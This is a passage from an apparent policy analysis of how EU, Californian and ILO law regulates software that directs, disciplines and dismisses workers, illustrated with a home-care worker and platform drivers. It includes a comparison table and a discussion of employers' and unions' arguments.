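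If a case began with complaints from three families, and the software's log was one of several pieces of evidence, probably neither word would apply. Employers therefore have a reason to describe the software as one factor among many. A worker who disagrees would have to show how the decision was really made, which is hard without access to the firm's messages.

The effect of a corroboration rule also depends heavily on what counts as corroboration. The agency's records of arrival times come from the same phones as the software's recommendation, so they would repeat any error in it. A telephone call to the client would provide an independent check. Andon Labs, which knew of earlier formal conversations before it dismissed its shop employee, could probably have met such a rule easily.

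SB 947 improves on simple approval because it requires the reviewer to find separate evidence. Reviewers often miss a machine's errors when they see only its output, and looking for other evidence makes them more likely to find a reason to disagree. But the requirement applies only at the end of a process in which software may have directed the worker for years.

Another California measure, AB 1979, concerns clinical judgement in health care. Such a rule can cover decisions that SB 947 does not, because a nurse may have good reason to depart from a software instruction long before anyone considers disciplining her. It would probably help the home-care worker less. She saw that the client was ill, but she is not a licensed clinician, so the law may not treat her observation as a clinical judgement.

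### Review after the decision

Unlike a human decision, human review comes after the software has acted, and usually only if the worker asks. Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive lets workers ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making the decision, or offer compensation if correction is no longer possible. It must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future, including changing the system or switching it off if necessary.

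This duty to repair the system is unusual and valuable, because without it a firm could keep correcting individual drivers' accounts without fixing the underlying fault. Under Article 10, even if no one complains, platforms must evaluate at least every two years how individual automated decisions affect working conditions and equal treatment, and must involve workers' representatives.

The AI Act requires employers to give oversight of high-risk systems to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor how the systems work. Developers must design the systems so that these people can interpret, override and stop them. The Act does not give workers a right to have one of these people review a particular decision. A worker who wants such a review would have to rely on the GDPR, which provides for one only if the decision was fully automated.

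Convention 193 would extend rights like these beyond Europe. Its provisions on automated systems cover telling platform workers that such systems are in use, explaining decisions to them and having a person review those decisions. Adoption required two-thirds of the votes cast by delegates of governments, employers and workers. Each government must bring the convention before its parliament or other competent authority, normally within a year, but it can decline to ratify even if its delegates voted in favour. A country that ratifies must bring its law and practice into line and report regularly to the ILO, which can criticise but not fine it. ILO conventions normally take effect a year after two countries have ratified them, so this one gives no worker an enforceable right yet.

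### A collective say

Individual rights help a driver who has lost his account more than a care worker whose whole district is given too little time. Article 13 of the directive requires platforms to inform and consult workers' representatives before they introduce automated systems or change them substantially. The representatives can bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable costs. Where there are no representatives, Article 14 requires the platform to inform the workers directly, but it does not have to consult them.

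Neither article gives workers the binding say that González-Ricoy thinks they need, though national law or a collective agreement could add a veto.

Employees of conventional firms have even fewer rights at EU level. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that no existing EU law covers every tool these firms use. The directive covers only platforms, the AI Act only software that meets its definition of AI, and the GDPR only personal data. A system can comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets.

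The Commission's planned Quality Jobs Act is meant to fill this gap. Parliament has called for legislation on algorithmic management (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). A second consultation with unions and employers' organisations, which ran until 28 September, proposed more transparency about automated decisions and limits on excessive monitoring (*Labour exploitation and AI oversight targeted in EU's push*, The Brussels Times). Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to guarantee independent human review, require employers to suspend harmful systems, and hold employers responsible even when a vendor supplies the software.

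The Commission has not yet adopted the act and, according to Castania's *In Europa serve un lavoro di qualità*, is still preparing to present it in December. Adoption by the Commission would only produce a proposal, which Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on. The Platform Work Directive took five years to get from proposal to the deadline for national implementation. At the same speed, employees would gain their new rights at the end of 2031.

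### After the 2 December deadline

Even platform workers mostly lack the directive's protections, because it takes effect through national laws and few countries have passed them. The deadline was 2 December 2026. In late November, Human Rights Watch counted three countries that had passed such laws, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) adds Lithuania, which makes four of the 27 member states. Around ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive.

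Germany has no bill. Its labour ministry confirmed that it had missed the deadline and promised a draft soon, according to onvista's *Keine Verbesserung für Lieferfahrer* (2026). Dnews' *Greece Moves to Rein In AI-Driven Workplace Decisions, Strengthen Gig Worker Rights* reports that the Greek government has submitted a bill that would require human oversight of significant decisions.

The delay matters because a worker generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until national law contains it. If an app closes a Berlin courier's account tomorrow, the courier can use the GDPR but not Article 10. The Commission can take late countries to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for being late to put the whistleblower directive into national law. But such a fine goes to the EU rather than to the courier.

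A law passed on time may also be weak. dv.ee's *Платформы довольны* (2026) describes Estonia's July draft as a minimal version that pleased the platforms Bolt and Wolt. The draft required a person to take part in decisions to dismiss workers, block their accounts or restrict their pay. "Take part" is looser than the directive's wording and could perhaps cover someone who approves a list of decisions. Bolt expected its drivers to remain independent contractors.

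Workers' employment status affects which protections they get. Under the EU Platform Work Directive, the law presumes that a worker is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls her, and the platform must prove otherwise. The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that these facts include automated monitoring and decisions, whatever the contract calls the worker. A platform's use of an AI supervisor that gives detailed orders is therefore evidence that its workers are employees. Most of the rules on automated decisions also protect self-employed workers, but those on health and safety protect only employees.

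Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute is more worried about how some governments will use the directive than about the delay. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) reports her warning that Czechia may use it as a Trojan horse to weaken labour law in other sectors.

### Six decisions compared

The table shows which rules could apply to six kinds of decision. It omits the Quality Jobs Act because the act has no adopted text, and it omits AB 1979 because that bill concerns clinical judgement, which is not one of the six.

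| Decision | GDPR Article 22 | Platform Work Directive | AI Act, from December 2027 | SB 947, from July 2027 | Convention 193, if ratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Yes, if fully automated | Notice and limits on data | Oversight, notice and explanation | No | Mainly notice |
| Task assignment | Only if fully automated and significant | Notice, explanation and review | Only if based on behaviour or traits | No | Notice, and review if it affects access to work |
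| Pace | Rarely | No undue pressure on employees | If the system monitors or evaluates workers | No | Mainly notice |
| Pay | If fully automated and significant | Notice and explanation, with written reasons if the platform refuses payment | If the system decides terms of work | No | Notice, explanation and review |
| Discipline | If fully automated and significant | A person decides on suspensions and similar penalties | Oversight, notice and explanation | A person corroborates | Notice, explanation and review |
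| Dismissal | Yes, if fully automated | A person decides | Oversight, notice and explanation | A person corroborates | Notice, explanation and review |

The law protects workers most strongly against dismissal and least against decisions about their pace of work, which is understandable because losing a job harms a worker more than losing a few minutes. But AI supervisors make far more decisions about tasks and pace than about dismissals, so the strongest rules cover only a tiny share of their decisions.

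### A stream of small instructions

Suppose the agency's software cuts five minutes from each of a care worker's ten daily visits. Over a five-day week, she loses more than four hours with her clients. But Article 22 concerns "a decision", and a regulator is unlikely to say that any one of these 50 cuts affects her as seriously as losing her account would.

A lawyer could argue that the target behind the cuts is the decision. The *SCHUFA* judgment offers some support, because the court treated the production of a credit score as a decision even though a bank acted on it later. By analogy, the software's calculation of how long visits should last might be a significant decision, and each instruction its result. But if the owner chose the target herself, a human made that decision and Article 22 does not apply. The rule would therefore protect workers from targets that software sets, but not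 from a harsh target that an owner sets and software enforces.

Individual review is also too slow. If the care worker contests an instruction, the reply is not due for two weeks, long after the visit in question has ended. By then, at 48 instructions a shift, she may have received 480 more over ten shifts.

Rules about working conditions suit a stream of instructions better than rules about individual decisions do. Article 12 of the Platform Work Directive requires platforms to assess the risks that automated systems pose to employees' health, and forbids them to use the systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers. A labour inspector can apply this to a month of schedules without identifying any single instruction as excessive. The EU's general health and safety directive of 1989 already requires conventional employers to adapt work to the individual, in particular to relieve monotonous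 work and work at a fixed pace.

California's AB 701, a law on warehouse quotas that took effect in 2022, is a more concrete example. Large warehouses must tell workers what their quotas are and may not enforce one that prevents them from taking breaks or using the toilet. The law applies whether software, a manager or both set the quota. A similar law for home care could set a minimum length for visits or require the agency to pay for time that a care worker spends with a sick client. Either would help the care worker more than a right to ask why the software sent her away.

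Labour law protects care workers, while the GDPR also protects their clients, because it covers anyone whose data a firm uses. If software alone cuts a sick woman's care from 45 minutes to 20, she may have a better claim under Article 22 than the care worker does, because one short visit could put her in hospital. But she would first have to learn that software made the decision, and the care worker may not know to tell her.

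### Employers' objections and the replies

Employers object mainly to cost. BusinessEurope (2026), which represents employers at EU level, argues in its reply to the Commission's consultation that quality jobs result from competitiveness. dv.ee reports that Wolt welcomed Estonia's minimal law because, in its view, anything beyond the directive's text would have been an unjustified administrative burden. Employers can also complain that the rules overlap, since a platform that uses AI to rate couriers will have to inform the couriers under three EU laws, each with its own terms.

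Unions answer that existing protections haven't reached most of the people who need them. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) lists algorithmic management among the job-quality problems that the EU should address. According to Europinione, ETUC confederal secretary Tea Jarc says that invasive algorithmic management is spreading as firms adopt AI, and that countries without the directive deny millions of workers basic rights.

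The cost objection to broad notice duties has some merit. A shop that assigns shifts with a spreadsheet shouldn't have to write to its staff each time somebody edits a formula, and nobody would read the notices if it did. Combining the three EU notices into one would save money without taking anything from workers.

The objection that human review takes too much work has very little force when the decision is a dismissal. Uber says it deactivated 126 drivers for low ratings in 2021, and it cites that small number as a reason why its fine is excessive. If a person had spent two hours on each driver, the work would have taken 252 hours, or just over six weeks for one employee. A careful human decision in every case would therefore probably have cost Uber almost nothing.

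Fraud suspensions are a harder case, because there may be many more of them and a delay could let a dishonest driver keep cheating customers. A short automatic pause followed by a prompt human decision might be a reasonable compromise, with back pay for drivers who did nothing wrong. But Article 10 of the directive doesn't appear to allow even a short automatic pause, since it requires a human to decide on any suspension. Platforms would have to keep reviewers on duty at night, which is a real expense, though they already pay for night staff to handle passengers' emergency reports.

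Limits on pace would probably cost employers the most, because they restrict how much work a firm can get from each hour. If the agency could not send a worker away from a sick client, it would need more staff or fewer clients, and the local authority that pays for the visits might have to pay more.
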